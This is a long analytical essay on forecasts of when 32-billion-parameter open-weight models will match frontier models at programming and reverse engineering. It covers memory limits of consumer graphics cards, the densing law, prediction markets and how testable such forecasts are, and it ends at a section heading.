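# Forecasts of when 32-billion-parameter models will match frontier coding and reverse-engineering ability, and how such forecasts have fared

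## What a forecast about a 32-billion-parameter model has to specify

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developers adjusted during training. The models that write and analyse software best run on many processors in data centres. Several forecasters expect much smaller models, some of which fit on a single graphics card in a desktop computer, to do soon what only the largest models can do now. About 32 billion parameters (32B) is a common reference size for these smaller models.

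In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Ahmad Osman makes a typical forecast of this kind. Osman, who runs Osmantic, a company that helps people run AI on their own machines, expects one RTX 5090, NVIDIA's largest consumer card, to deliver the ability of GLM 5.2 by late 2027. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters and today needs a workstation or a server. It is unclear what a model running on that card would have to do by then for Osman to have been right.

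The answer matters for security as well as for hobbyists' budgets. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that once a developer lets people download a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them. If the model also fits on one graphics card, hardware is no longer much of an obstacle.

### Two ways of counting parameters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model "open-weight" if the public can download its weights. Every model that people run at home is open-weight. The size of such a model may mean either of two things.

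A dense model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model keeps most of its parameters in separate blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so its active parameter count is much smaller than its total. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba has released both kinds. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from February 2026, has 397 billion parameters and activates 17 billion per token. It has 512 experts, and each token passes through ten chosen by the router and one shared by all tokens. Qwen3.6-27B, from April, is dense and uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token. It has about a fifteenth as many total parameters as the older model but almost 60% more active ones.

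The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may select any expert for the next token and so all of them have to be in memory. The active count determines how much the machine has to read and calculate per token, and therefore its speed. *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (Voltgrid News, 2026) collected test results for the successor to the 27B model on small desktop machines, including one from Dell that can read 273 gigabytes (GB) a second from memory. A 27B model takes up about 14.6 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the machine has to read all of it for each token, so the maximum speed is about 19 tokens a second. The measured speed was 11. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, would take more memory on the same machine but read about a ninth as much per token.

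A forecast about "a 32B model" has to specify whether the limit applies to total or active parameters, because the choice can change the outcome. If it applies to active parameters, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B already qualifies, though it needs about 200 GB even when compressed. For claims about a single card, the total is what matters. Models sold as "32B", such as Qwen3-32B, also have closer to 33 billion parameters, so a limit of "at most 32 billion" would exclude the models it was meant to cover.

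### Why the line falls near 32 billion

The memory the parameters take, in bytes, is their number times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers commonly release parameters at 16 bits each. Quantization stores them with fewer bits so that the model fits into less memory, with some loss of accuracy.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
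| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| A dense 32B model | 32B | 32B | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 794 GB | 397 GB | 198.5 GB |

The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page. Its predecessor, the RTX 4090, has 24 GB, as does AMD's RX 7900 XTX, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition*. At 16 bits per weight, a 32B model takes up 64 GB, twice the memory of the largest consumer card. At 8 bits it fills that card, leaving no memory for the computation. At 4 bits it leaves 16 GB free on the RTX 5090 and 8 GB on the other two.

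The free space matters because a running model needs working memory. It stores intermediate results for each token it has read (the key-value cache) to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with the length of the text. In a study of consumer cards, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, budgeted 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits (real files run slightly over the theoretical half byte), 6.6 GiB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB of overhead. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) On these assumptions, the largest model that fits is about 27B on a 24 GB card and about 40B on a 32 GB card. A 32B model needs about 24.7 GiB, which is too much for an RTX 4090 but fits on an RTX 5090.

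Eight thousand tokens is very little for programming, where a model has to hold source files, error messages and its own earlier steps. In the Hugging Face model card *Qwen3.6 27B*, the developers advise leaving room for at least 128,000. Only 16 of this model's 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, so scaling up Epoch AI's cache figure, which would put 128,000 tokens far beyond any consumer card, overstates the memory it needs. Each of those 16 layers stores two vectors for each of four attention heads, and each vector has 256 numbers, so every token adds 16 × 2 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 numbers, or 64 KiB at 16 bits per number. The cache for 128K tokens therefore takes 8 GiB. With weights and overhead, the model needs about 23.6 GiB, which by Epoch AI's accounting is slightly too much for the 24 GB card but fits comfortably on the 32 GB one. Halving the precision of the cache would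 make the model fit on the 24 GB card too.

32B is therefore a round number near a real but imprecise boundary. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* announcement calls 27 billion "the most widely deployed open-source scale". Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page groups all models from 4B to 40B into one class of small models.

Hardware is a worse yardstick than parameters because what people can buy keeps changing, and has recently got worse. Epoch AI priced the RTX 5090 at under $2,500, but by September 2026 the cheapest American listings had passed $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* that the high price of larger memory chips was holding up a refreshed line of cards. The Dell machine in Voltgrid News' comparison offers 64 GB, shared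 between processor and graphics, for less than $6,000. A forecast about what "runs at home" could therefore come true because someone bought a machine with more memory, even if small models had not improved, so a forecaster who means a single card should name it.

A forecast should also specify the model's numerical precision, for a similar reason. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* guide puts the memory needs of the 27B model in that series at 56 GB for the 16-bit version and 16 to 19 GB at 4 bits. The two versions behave somewhat differently, and only the 4-bit one runs on an RTX 5090. A score from the 16-bit version is therefore weaker evidence of what the card's owner gets than of what 27 billion parameters can do.

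### Programming, reverse engineering and the harness

Forecasters often treat "coding" as one ability. In an ordinary programming task, a model might get a calendar library's source code and a user's complaint that the library rejects 29 February 2028 as an invalid date. The model searches for the function that checks dates, finds that it always gives February 28 days, corrects the rule, and runs the library's tests to see whether anything else broke. It can use the names of files and functions as a guide throughout, and the tests quickly show whether the repair works.

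Reverse engineering means working out what a program does, or how it was built, without its source code. Suppose an old machine tool saves its settings in a file that no other software can open, and the manufacturer no longer exists. The model gets only the compiled program, a long list of processor instructions with nearly all names and comments removed. It has to find the code that writes the file, identify a loop that combines each byte with a changing number, infer that the loop scrambles the data, and write a script to unscramble it. Turning the instructions back into readable code (decompilation) helps, but the result is a reconstruction because many different source programs compile to the same instructions. There are no tests to run here, but sensible settings in the script's output show that the inference was right.

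Coding and reverse engineering overlap, because a model that cannot program will make little progress on a compiled file. But small models may not catch up in both at the same time, and success with the calendar bug is poor evidence that a model will succeed with the machine tool.

In both cases the model works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, files and repeated attempts. A model by itself can only produce text. The harness turns some of that text into commands, runs them and feeds back the results, and it removes old material when the history gets too long. On BrowseComp, a test of research on the web, Qwen's 397B model scored 69.0 with one rule for removing old material and 78.6 with another. On BabyVision, a visual test, it scored 43.3 without a tool for running code and 52.3 with it. These changes moved the same model's scores by nine or ten points, while Alibaba reports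 that Qwen3.6-27B leads the 397B model by only one point on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. A comparison that lets the harness vary may therefore reflect differences between harnesses more than differences between models.

### A fixed target and a moving one

The frontier is the best performance available from a model of any size at a given date. A forecast that a 32-billion-parameter model will match it can mean the frontier on the day of the forecast or on the day somebody checks. The first is a fixed target, such as the score of a named model in December 2026, while the second moves as better models are released.

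Let F(t) be the frontier's score at time t and S(t) the best small model's score. If small models trail by a constant lag L, then S(t) = F(t − L), and a small model reaches each score a time L after the frontier does. If L is nine months, a small model would match the December 2026 frontier score in September 2027. It would still trail the September 2027 frontier, because the gap, F(t) − F(t − L), stays above zero as long as the frontier keeps rising.

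Small models can catch up only by improving faster than the frontier. In Epoch AI's data from LM Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, the best models that run on one consumer graphics card gained 125 rating points a year, while the frontier gained 80. At those rates, a gap of 90 points would close in two years, since 90 / (125 − 80) = 2. Treating that crossing as a prediction would be rash. The frontier includes models of every size, so small models can match it but not pass it, and the two straight-line trends must stop holding at or before the point where they cross. Scores can also converge when abilities differ, because a test without enough hard questions lets both large and small models approach full marks.

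L depends on what one measures. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites an AISI finding that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. That figure covers open models of any size, most of which would not fit on a desktop, so using it in a forecast about 32B models would be a mistake.

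### From slogan to forecast

A testable forecast has to specify the model's size, the target, the test and the date. Osman did better than most by naming a card, a model to match and a rough date, but he didn't name a test. The choice of test alone can determine whether a forecast came true. Qwen3.6-27B beats its 397B predecessor on the programming tests that Alibaba reports but loses to it on several tests of knowledge, so two honest judges could disagree about whether it has matched the larger model.

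Now take the vaguest version, "a 32B model will soon be as good as the best". One way to make it scorable is this:

> By 31 December 2027, an open-weight model with at most 34 billion total parameters, stored at 4 bits and running on one 32 GB graphics card, will equal or beat the highest Terminal-Bench v2.1 score that Artificial Analysis listed for any model on 5 December 2026. An independent tester will use the same harness, time limit and number of attempts as Artificial Analysis did, and will average five runs.

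Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The limit of 34 billion parameters includes the models that people call 32B, and specifying the version number keeps later changes to the tasks from affecting the result. Averaging helps because scores vary. Even Qwen's own pages list both 76.4 and 76.2 for the 397B model on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast's wording serves as its resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether it came true.

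A remaining weakness is that by late 2027 the tasks or their solutions may have entered the training data, which is known as contamination. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. A more careful forecaster would add a second test with unpublished tasks. Reverse engineering needs a separate forecast, with tasks based on compiled programs.

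A forecast that includes a probability can also be scored. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Replacing "on 5 December 2026" with "on the day of the test" turns this into a forecast about the moving frontier. If 32-billion-parameter models always trail the frontier by nine months, the original forecast comes true with three months to spare, but the revised one fails every year it is repeated.

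## Published forecasts for small and open models, and what would settle them

Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast that a 32-billion-parameter model will match a frontier model in both programming and reverse engineering. Some forecasters name a date by which a model running on one machine will program as well as a particular larger model. Others name a date by which open-weight models of any size will be as good at hacking as the best closed ones. Forecasts rarely mention reverse engineering, probably because most forecasters extrapolate from past scores and, as the software developer jyn (2026) notes in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, few standard benchmarks cover attacks that depend on it.

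### Forecasts for a single machine

The closest match is a February 2026 newsletter post, Engineered Intelligence's *When Can You Run Claude Code Overnight, On Your Own Hardware?* Its author runs coding agents overnight on rented models and wants to know when a $2,200 Mac Mini with 64 GB of memory could take over. The post forecasts that the "best local 32B coding model" will roughly match OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by August 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by February 2027.

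All three of those larger models came out within two weeks of one another in November 2025, but the timetable spreads the dates for small models to match them over six months. By February 2027 Opus 4.5 will be 15 months old, yet the author describes the local model of that date as 6 to 12 months behind. The author may have set the later date to allow for difficulty, since he or she thinks that Claude's lead in coding has been unusually durable and that quantization damages code more than conversation. But the post doesn't derive either date. The author lists four trends (smaller models, cheaper hardware, faster software, better harnesses) and holds that they multiply. This counts some progress twice, because the author also relies on Epoch AI's estimate that models on one consumer card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and that lag already includes any gains from smaller models and better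 quantization.

The closest the post comes to a test is a comparison on LM Arena's coding leaderboard. In February, Opus 4.5 scored about 1538 points, and the best open models of any size scored 1443 to 1460. A model that leads by d points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes, which implies that users preferred Opus about 61 to 63% of the time. The author would reconsider switching if a 32B model came within 30 points, a gap at which the leading model should win 54% of the votes.

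Users' votes are weak evidence of whether a model can work overnight without supervision, which is what the author needs. Two models could get nearly equal votes and still differ widely in how often they finish a long run without a mistake. Suppose one model gets an import (a line that loads other code) wrong in 3% of the files it edits, and the other in 0.3%. Over a run of 40 files, the chance of no such mistake is about 30% (0.97^40) for the first model and 89% for the second.

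Osman's late-2027 forecast for the RTX 5090 also has a fixed target, GLM 5.2. He expects some gap between open models and the frontier to remain. He calls his date conservative and bases it on a published rule that the parameters needed for a given ability halve every three and a half months. One of his slides defines similar ability only as similar or better benchmark scores and performance, and he declared an earlier forecast of his correct without naming a benchmark. For now, other people cannot score the new forecast.

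In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* (June 2026), Saagar Pateder expects an open-weight model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to fit in 16 GB of memory by early 2029. At the time of writing, Fable 5 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and GLM 5.2 scored 51, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). Pateder therefore allows a little over a year more than Osman for a model that scores nine points higher and uses half the memory. A 32B model would not fit, because at 4 bits its parameters alone take up all 16 GB.

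Pateder's forecast comes from a table with a row for each level of ability and a column for each amount of memory, from what a $1,000 computer has today to what a $5,000 one has. The dates assume that open models trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks, and they don't account for improvements in laptops. They also cover benchmark scores only. Pateder is one of very few forecasters to estimate how much longer parity in real work will take, and expects another 6 to 12 months. For Fable 5 on a 16 GB laptop, that means some time between mid-2029 and early 2030.

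### Forecasts for open models of any size

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to a small group of partner organisations. Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* tracks how soon open-weight models, which anyone can download, will match it. It measures time-to-parity, the number of days between the first frontier model to pass a given score on SWE-bench Verified and the first open-weight model to do so. Time-to-parity fell from 440 days for a score of 49% to 106 days for a score of 80%. The series includes only scores that an open-weight model has already reached, so it leaves out any gaps that have not yet closed, however long they have lasted.

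Citizen Hacker forecasts an 85% probability of full parity before the end of 2026. Full parity means equalling Mythos on three tests: 94.5% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro (a harder programming test) and 83.1% on CyberGym, which requires a model to write working exploits for known vulnerabilities. For each test, the project fits a growth curve to the best scores so far, repeats the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data, and calculates the share of fits that reach the Mythos score by 31 December. It then multiplies the three shares, so three shares of 95%, for example, would give 86%. The calculation does not directly use the shrinking delays.

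Each curve rests on only five or six points, and resampling them cannot show whether the curve has the wrong shape. Multiplying the shares treats the three tests as independent, although Citizen Hacker argues that better reasoning drives the other two abilities. If anything, this mistake makes the forecast too low. More seriously, the curves follow the best "non-restricted" model, a group that includes closed models sold over the internet. When the project published its figures, the best such model on GPQA Diamond was Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2 points short of Mythos, while the best open-weight model was 6.1 points short. The 85% is therefore the probability of something easier than open-weight parity. GLM 5.3 has since passed the CyberGym threshold, according to the score jyn reports, so the outcome now depends on the other two tests.

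jyn's own forecast, from 4 September 2026, is that a GLM model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra will probably appear within a year. The argument is short. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, has usually trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by three to six months. Adding that lag to the date of the post gives December 2026 to March 2027, so a full year is a generous allowance. What "Astra-level" means is less clear. The post compares models on CyberGym, for which OpenAI had published no Astra score, and on ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100% and an equal would therefore need full marks. Size is not part of the forecast either. Even the smaller GLM 5.3-flash, which prompted the post, needs hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000.

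In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a straight line through a popular chart of how many months open models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index, and predicted that the gap would reach zero on that date. The date has passed and the gap remains. On 26 November the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46 or 47 points, according to FutureSearch, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 64.6.

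Dborin meant the title as a warning. Repeating the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average gap of just under five months, with almost no trend. Coding was the exception, where the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two. So a forecaster who looked only at coding in June had good reason to expect convergence, but most of the other benchmarks were evidence against it.

The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in August that no single line fits the gap, because it moves in cycles. A frontier lab finds a new way to improve models, such as training them to reason at length, and jumps ahead. Other labs work out what it did and catch up, until the next jump. If this is right, a line fitted during the catching-up phase will give a date that is too early. Dborin's chart looks like an example, because its gap had been shrinking since mid-2024.

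Nathan Lambert also expects a gap, but one that established benchmarks would miss. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight labs will keep pace on those benchmarks, while closed models remain more robust and pull ahead in work where each user keeps bringing new problems. He argues that reinforcement learning, which now dominates training, benefits from real use, and that closed labs have the products in which people do that work. He also expects Chinese open-weight labs to run into funding trouble, perhaps before the end of 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. Few results would clearly count against these two forecasts, because a tie on benchmarks would fit the first and a widening gap would fit the second. His expectation that American open models will start regaining users in early 2027 is easier to check.

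FutureSearch's forecast about the moving frontier is much more exact. It gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will hold first place on a major combined leaderboard for at least a quarter of the days in 2027, with ties counting as half days. The chance of an open model leading at all is 35 to 45%, so a model that took the lead would have only about a one-in-three chance of keeping it long enough. The median lead on such leaderboards lasts about seven weeks, and the condition requires 13 weeks.

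### Prediction markets

On Manifold, people bet play money on questions, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5*, which has a deadline at the end of 2026, stood at 86% on 23 February. That price is more than nine months old, and the condition is easier to meet than the title suggests. An open model of any size qualifies if it beats Opus 4.5 in one "major benchmark category" where Opus led when the market opened. The rule gives SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and GPQA as examples, followed by "etc.", so it is unclear whether a win on another test would count.

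A second market, Manifold's *Can model 90% as good as o4-mini be created with open source*, does limit model size. It also requires the model to be created with under $500 of computing, and it stood at 18% on 9 May 2026. OpenAI released o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in April 2025. The starting model must have fewer than 80 billion parameters if dense, or fewer than 40 billion active parameters if it is a mixture of experts. To count as "90% as good", the new model must differ from o4-mini by at most 0.32 in Cohen's d over five runs of AgentBench, which tests models acting as agents. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, so if scores on individual tasks spread by about 25 points, the new model may score up to 8 points lower than o4-mini.

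The bet is about how much a hobbyist can get out of an old model with a good harness and a little extra training, so the 18% should not be read as doubt that small models can equal o4-mini. One trader pointed out that Qwen3.5 27B was probably better already, but the market's creator replied that it does not count because the starting model must date from June 2025 or earlier. If nobody makes a competent attempt, the creator will cancel all bets.

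Some prediction-market prices are hard to take seriously as forecasts. Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* stood at 75% in April 2026, although FutureSearch cites lags for this year of four months on average and eight months in a US government evaluation of one Chinese model. A commenter objected that the gap had been below a year for most of 2024 and all of 2025. Traders had bet only 765 units of play money in this market.

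### Which forecasts a stranger could score

| Forecast | Size limit | Target | Test | Date | Method | Could a stranger score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered Intelligence | 32B, on a 64 GB Mac Mini | Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro | None fixed | February 2027 | Several trends, judged together | Only after choosing a test |
| Osman | One 32 GB RTX 5090 | GLM 5.2 | None | Late 2027 | Halving rule | Only after choosing a test |
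| Pateder | 16 GB of memory | Fable 5 | Benchmarks, mainly the Artificial Analysis index | Early 2029 | Trend and a four-month lag | Nearly |
| Citizen Hacker | None | Mythos Preview | Three, with exact scores | End of 2026 (85%) | Fitted growth curves | Yes |
| jyn | None | GPT-6 Astra | None | September 2027 | Past lag | No |
| Interconnects | None | Moving frontier | None for the main bet | None for the main bet | Judgement | Only the side bets |
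| FutureSearch | None | Moving frontier | Days in first place | During 2027 (13%) | Two-step estimate | Yes |
| Manifold, Opus 4.5 | None | Opus 4.5 | Any major category | End of 2026 (86% in February) | Betting | In clear cases |
| Manifold, o4-mini | 80B dense or 40B active | Near o4-mini | AgentBench | 2027 (18% in May) | Betting | Yes, if someone tries |

The forecasts with the clearest rules are about open models of any size, or about old ones. The two closest to the 32B claim have no fixed test. One of them gives February 2027 as the date for matching Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen3.6-27B, released ten months before that date, scored 77.2%, so by that test the forecast is nearly fulfilled. Alex Ellis' blog post *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* warns against this reading because the test consists of public Python problems that developers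 can tune a model for. A forecast about unsupervised work on a company's own code would need a different test.

The Artificial Analysis index is the obvious choice for testing Osman's forecast, but its scale changes over time. GLM 5.2 scored 51 in mid-2026, while the leading open model in November scored 46 or 47. Since GLM 5.2 cannot have got worse, Artificial Analysis most likely changed the index in between. GPT-6 Astra also scored lower in November (56.9) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had in the summer (59). A small model that scores 51 in late 2027 could therefore be far better than GLM 5.2. A fair test would run both models on the same version of the index, with the small one in the compressed form that fits on the card.

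Such a rule is fairly easy to write. Manifold's *Open "Nano Banana Pro"‑Level Model on a Gaming GPU by 2028?*, a market about image generators, requires a model with downloadable weights that runs on a single consumer graphics card and has at least three of five listed abilities. Traders put the probability at 48%. Forecasters could use the same structure for programming today. Reverse engineering would need new tests first, because even CyberGym, the security test in Citizen Hacker's forecast, gives the model a program's source code.

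## Extrapolating capability per parameter

Osman's late-2027 date for the RTX 5090 relies on the densing law, which says that the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability halves at regular intervals. Xiao Chaojun and colleagues at Tsinghua University described it in a 2024 preprint and, using more models, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. If the law holds for programming, one can calculate from a large model's size when a 32B model will match it.

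### From a test score to a density

Capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's performance, divided by the number that model has. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Nobody has a reference model of every size, so the team estimated the reference size from two fitted curves.

One curve links size to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The team trained a set of small models on different amounts of text and measured their loss on the test questions. The results fit a power law:

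L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants estimated from the data. The first term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the second shrinks as it trains on more text.

The other curve is S-shaped and links loss to test score. When the loss is high, a model does little better than guessing. As the loss falls, the score climbs quickly and then flattens near its maximum. The team fitted this curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and found that it predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

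To find a released model's density, the team worked backwards. They took its test score, read off the loss that goes with that score, and solved the power law for N with the amount of training text held at a fixed value D₀:

N_eff = ((L − bD₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

This effective parameter count, divided by the model's real count N, is its density ρ. The team then plotted density against release date and fitted a line to the record-holders:

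ln(ρmax) = At + B

Here t is the number of days since Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023, and A is about 0.007 per day. Density doubles whenever At grows by ln 2, which takes 0.693 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. Individual models roughly fit this rate. The first Llama had a density below 0.1, and Google's Gemma 2 9B reached about 3 in mid-2024. Density therefore rose at least thirtyfold in 16 months, doubling every 3.3 months or faster.

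The 3.3-month figure comes from the preprint, which covered 29 open models. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the journal version covers 51 models, released between February 2023 and April 2025, and gives 3.5 months. The estimate hardly changed with the larger sample, which is mildly reassuring, although the two samples overlap and the method is the same.

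The backward step is unreliable near the top of a test's score range, where the S-curve is flat and a small difference in score implies a large difference in size. Suppose the odds of a correct answer on some test are proportional to the number of parameters. If test questions leaked into a model's training data and raised its score from 50% to 53%, the model would look 13% larger than it is. If the leak raised its score from 95% to 98%, the odds would go from 19 to 49, and the model would look more than two and a half times as large as it is. The team acknowledged that contamination makes some of its densities inaccurate and left the problem for later work.

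### Counting halvings

If a large model has N₀ parameters and the number needed to match its performance halves every T months, a 32B model should perform as well after T × log₂(N₀ / 32 billion) months.

| Starting point | Parameters | Halvings to 32B | At 3.5 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, total | 744B | 4.5 | 16 months | 32 months |
| GLM 5.2, active | 40B | 0.3 | 1 month | 2 months |
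| A frontier model, size assumed | 10,000B | 8.3 | 29 months | 58 months |

Sixteen months from mid-2026 is autumn 2027, only a month or two before Osman's date. With a halving time of seven months, the projected date would be early 2029.

Z.ai gave the 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters on its page for *GLM-5*, an earlier model with the same design. SemiAnalysis counted 753 billion in the files of GLM 5.2 itself, a difference too small to matter here. Errors in size have little effect on the forecast because doubling the starting size adds only one halving. Assuming 10 trillion parameters when the true number is 5 trillion puts the forecast off by three and a half months. An error in the halving time changes the predicted wait by the same percentage.

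The choice between total and active parameters matters much more, and the law doesn't settle it because it is based mostly on dense models. Counting only active parameters implies that the best dense 40B models already matched GLM 5.2 on the day it came out, which is hard to believe. Counting all parameters may overstate the gap, because most of GLM 5.2's experts are unused for any given token. If it performs like a dense 170B model, for example, the wait for a 32B model to match it is about eight months.

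The formula also assumes that the large model was as dense as any model of its date. Very large models are often less dense, because their developers can't afford to tune the training as carefully. In the Tsinghua data, Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models but not among the densest. If the record density when GLM 5.2 appeared was twice GLM 5.2's own, one halving had already happened, and the predicted wait falls from 16 months to about 12. Alibaba's models may be an extreme case. Going from 397 billion parameters to 27 billion takes 3.9 halvings, which should take more than 13 months, but Qwen3.6-27B scored slightly higher than its larger predecessor on SWE-bench Verified after two months. Either the 397B model was far below the record density, or SWE-bench Verified fails to measure much of what the extra parameters do.

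The fit covers 26 months and ends in April 2025. A forecast for October 2027 extends the line by another 30 months, longer than the period it was fitted to. The line also cannot continue indefinitely. After ten years of doubling every three and a half months, a 32B model would perform like a reference model with more than 10²⁰ parameters, although its file would still be only 16 GB.

All these dates are for matching fixed targets. The methods that make small models denser are mostly available to the builders of large ones too. If density grows at the same rate at every size, a 744B model will always have about 23 times the effective parameters of a 32B model released on the same day. The densing law therefore gives no reason to expect a 32B model to catch up with a frontier that is also improving.

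### Short exercises and long tasks

The team measured density with five tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, BBH has reasoning puzzles, and MATH has competition problems. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short Python functions. None of the five requires a model to navigate a large program, recover from its own errors over several hours, or read compiled code. HumanEval scores are evidence that a model can write a correct function from a given specification, which is the easy part of most programming jobs.

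The models were also base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. The team left out this later training because it would have obscured differences between the base models. Today's coding agents depend on it, so applying the law to them assumes that later training improves a model as much as multiplying its parameters by some factor, and that this factor is the same at 32 billion parameters as at 744 billion. Small models might instead gain more, because they start with more to learn, or less, because they cannot hold as long a plan.

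OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also don't publish the sizes of their models, so the extrapolation has no known size to start halving from. The table's figure of 10 trillion parameters is a guess.

### Facts take up space

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to infer those sizes from the facts the models can recall. Li argues that a model can derive a proof or a program from general principles but has to store an arbitrary fact. For example, if a university is known to have been founded after 1500, there are about 500 possible years, and storing the right one takes about 9 bits. Better training can't reduce that much further. Estimates of how much a model can store range from about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so a 32B model has room for 8 to 14 GB of facts and a 744B model for 190 to 330 GB.

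The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*, and a hard one asks for the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing size. For example, a question is in the third tier if a 7B model misses it and Qwen3-32B answers it correctly, and in the fourth if Qwen3-32B misses it and a 235B model answers it correctly.

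Across 89 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size. A revised version with 93 models gives a slope of about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did.

Li then added release date to the regression to see whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. The estimated change was −0.1 points a month in the original version and +0.13 in the revised one, and neither differs reliably from zero. The halving calculation predicts that a 32B model will match GLM 5.2 in 16 months. At the higher rate, it would gain only about 2 points in that time, while the difference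 in size corresponds to more than 20 points.

Published scores on other tests show a very different pattern, with open models of a fixed size gaining about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They gained only 0.03 on SimpleQA, which tests only facts, though just ten models had scores. The paper's evidence therefore supports something like the densing law for reasoning but shows that it fails for stored knowledge.

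Li nevertheless describes the result as a falsification of the law. Benjamin and Lawrence, who reran the analysis from the published code in spring 2026, disagree. They tested the finding that factual recall stays flat at a fixed size, for instance by allowing for differences between developers and by removing the models that define the tiers, and it held every time. They also accept that recall rises with size. But they point out that nobody meant the densing law to cover recall of obscure facts, so its failure there does not refute it elsewhere. They are right about this, and Li's own distinction between skills and facts leads to the same conclusion.

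Their objection to the size estimates is more damaging. The code set negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so inflated the size estimates for large ones. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Fixing both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though the two critics don't trust that figure either. Li changed the scoring in response, and the revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

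That tenfold range shifts the halving calculation by only six months either way. A 32B model would take 25 months to match GPT-5.5 at the central estimate, 19 at the low end and 31 at the high end. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, the target of Engineered Intelligence's forecast for February 2027, has 892 billion parameters, with a range from 279 billion to 2.9 trillion. Counting from November 2025, the same calculation gives a match at 32B in about April 2027, or anywhere from October 2026 to October 2027, a range that includes the forecast date. The estimates for Claude models may be too low, though, because these models often decline to answer when unsure, and a refusal counts as ignorance. Opus 4.8 comes out at only 236 billion, about a quarter of the figure for Opus 4.5, and Li attributes the drop to refusals.

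Benjamin and Lawrence distrust the densing law itself for other reasons. Its reference models were tiny, and it counts parameters rather than computing power, so the apparent gain in density might come largely from developers using ever more computing power to train small models. Some of it clearly does, since the first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. In the team's own power law, more text shrinks only the second term, so adding text brings diminishing returns at any fixed model size. A forecaster who expects the trend to last until late 2027 is assuming that better data and training methods will make up for those diminishing returns.

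### How much does a programmer need to remember?

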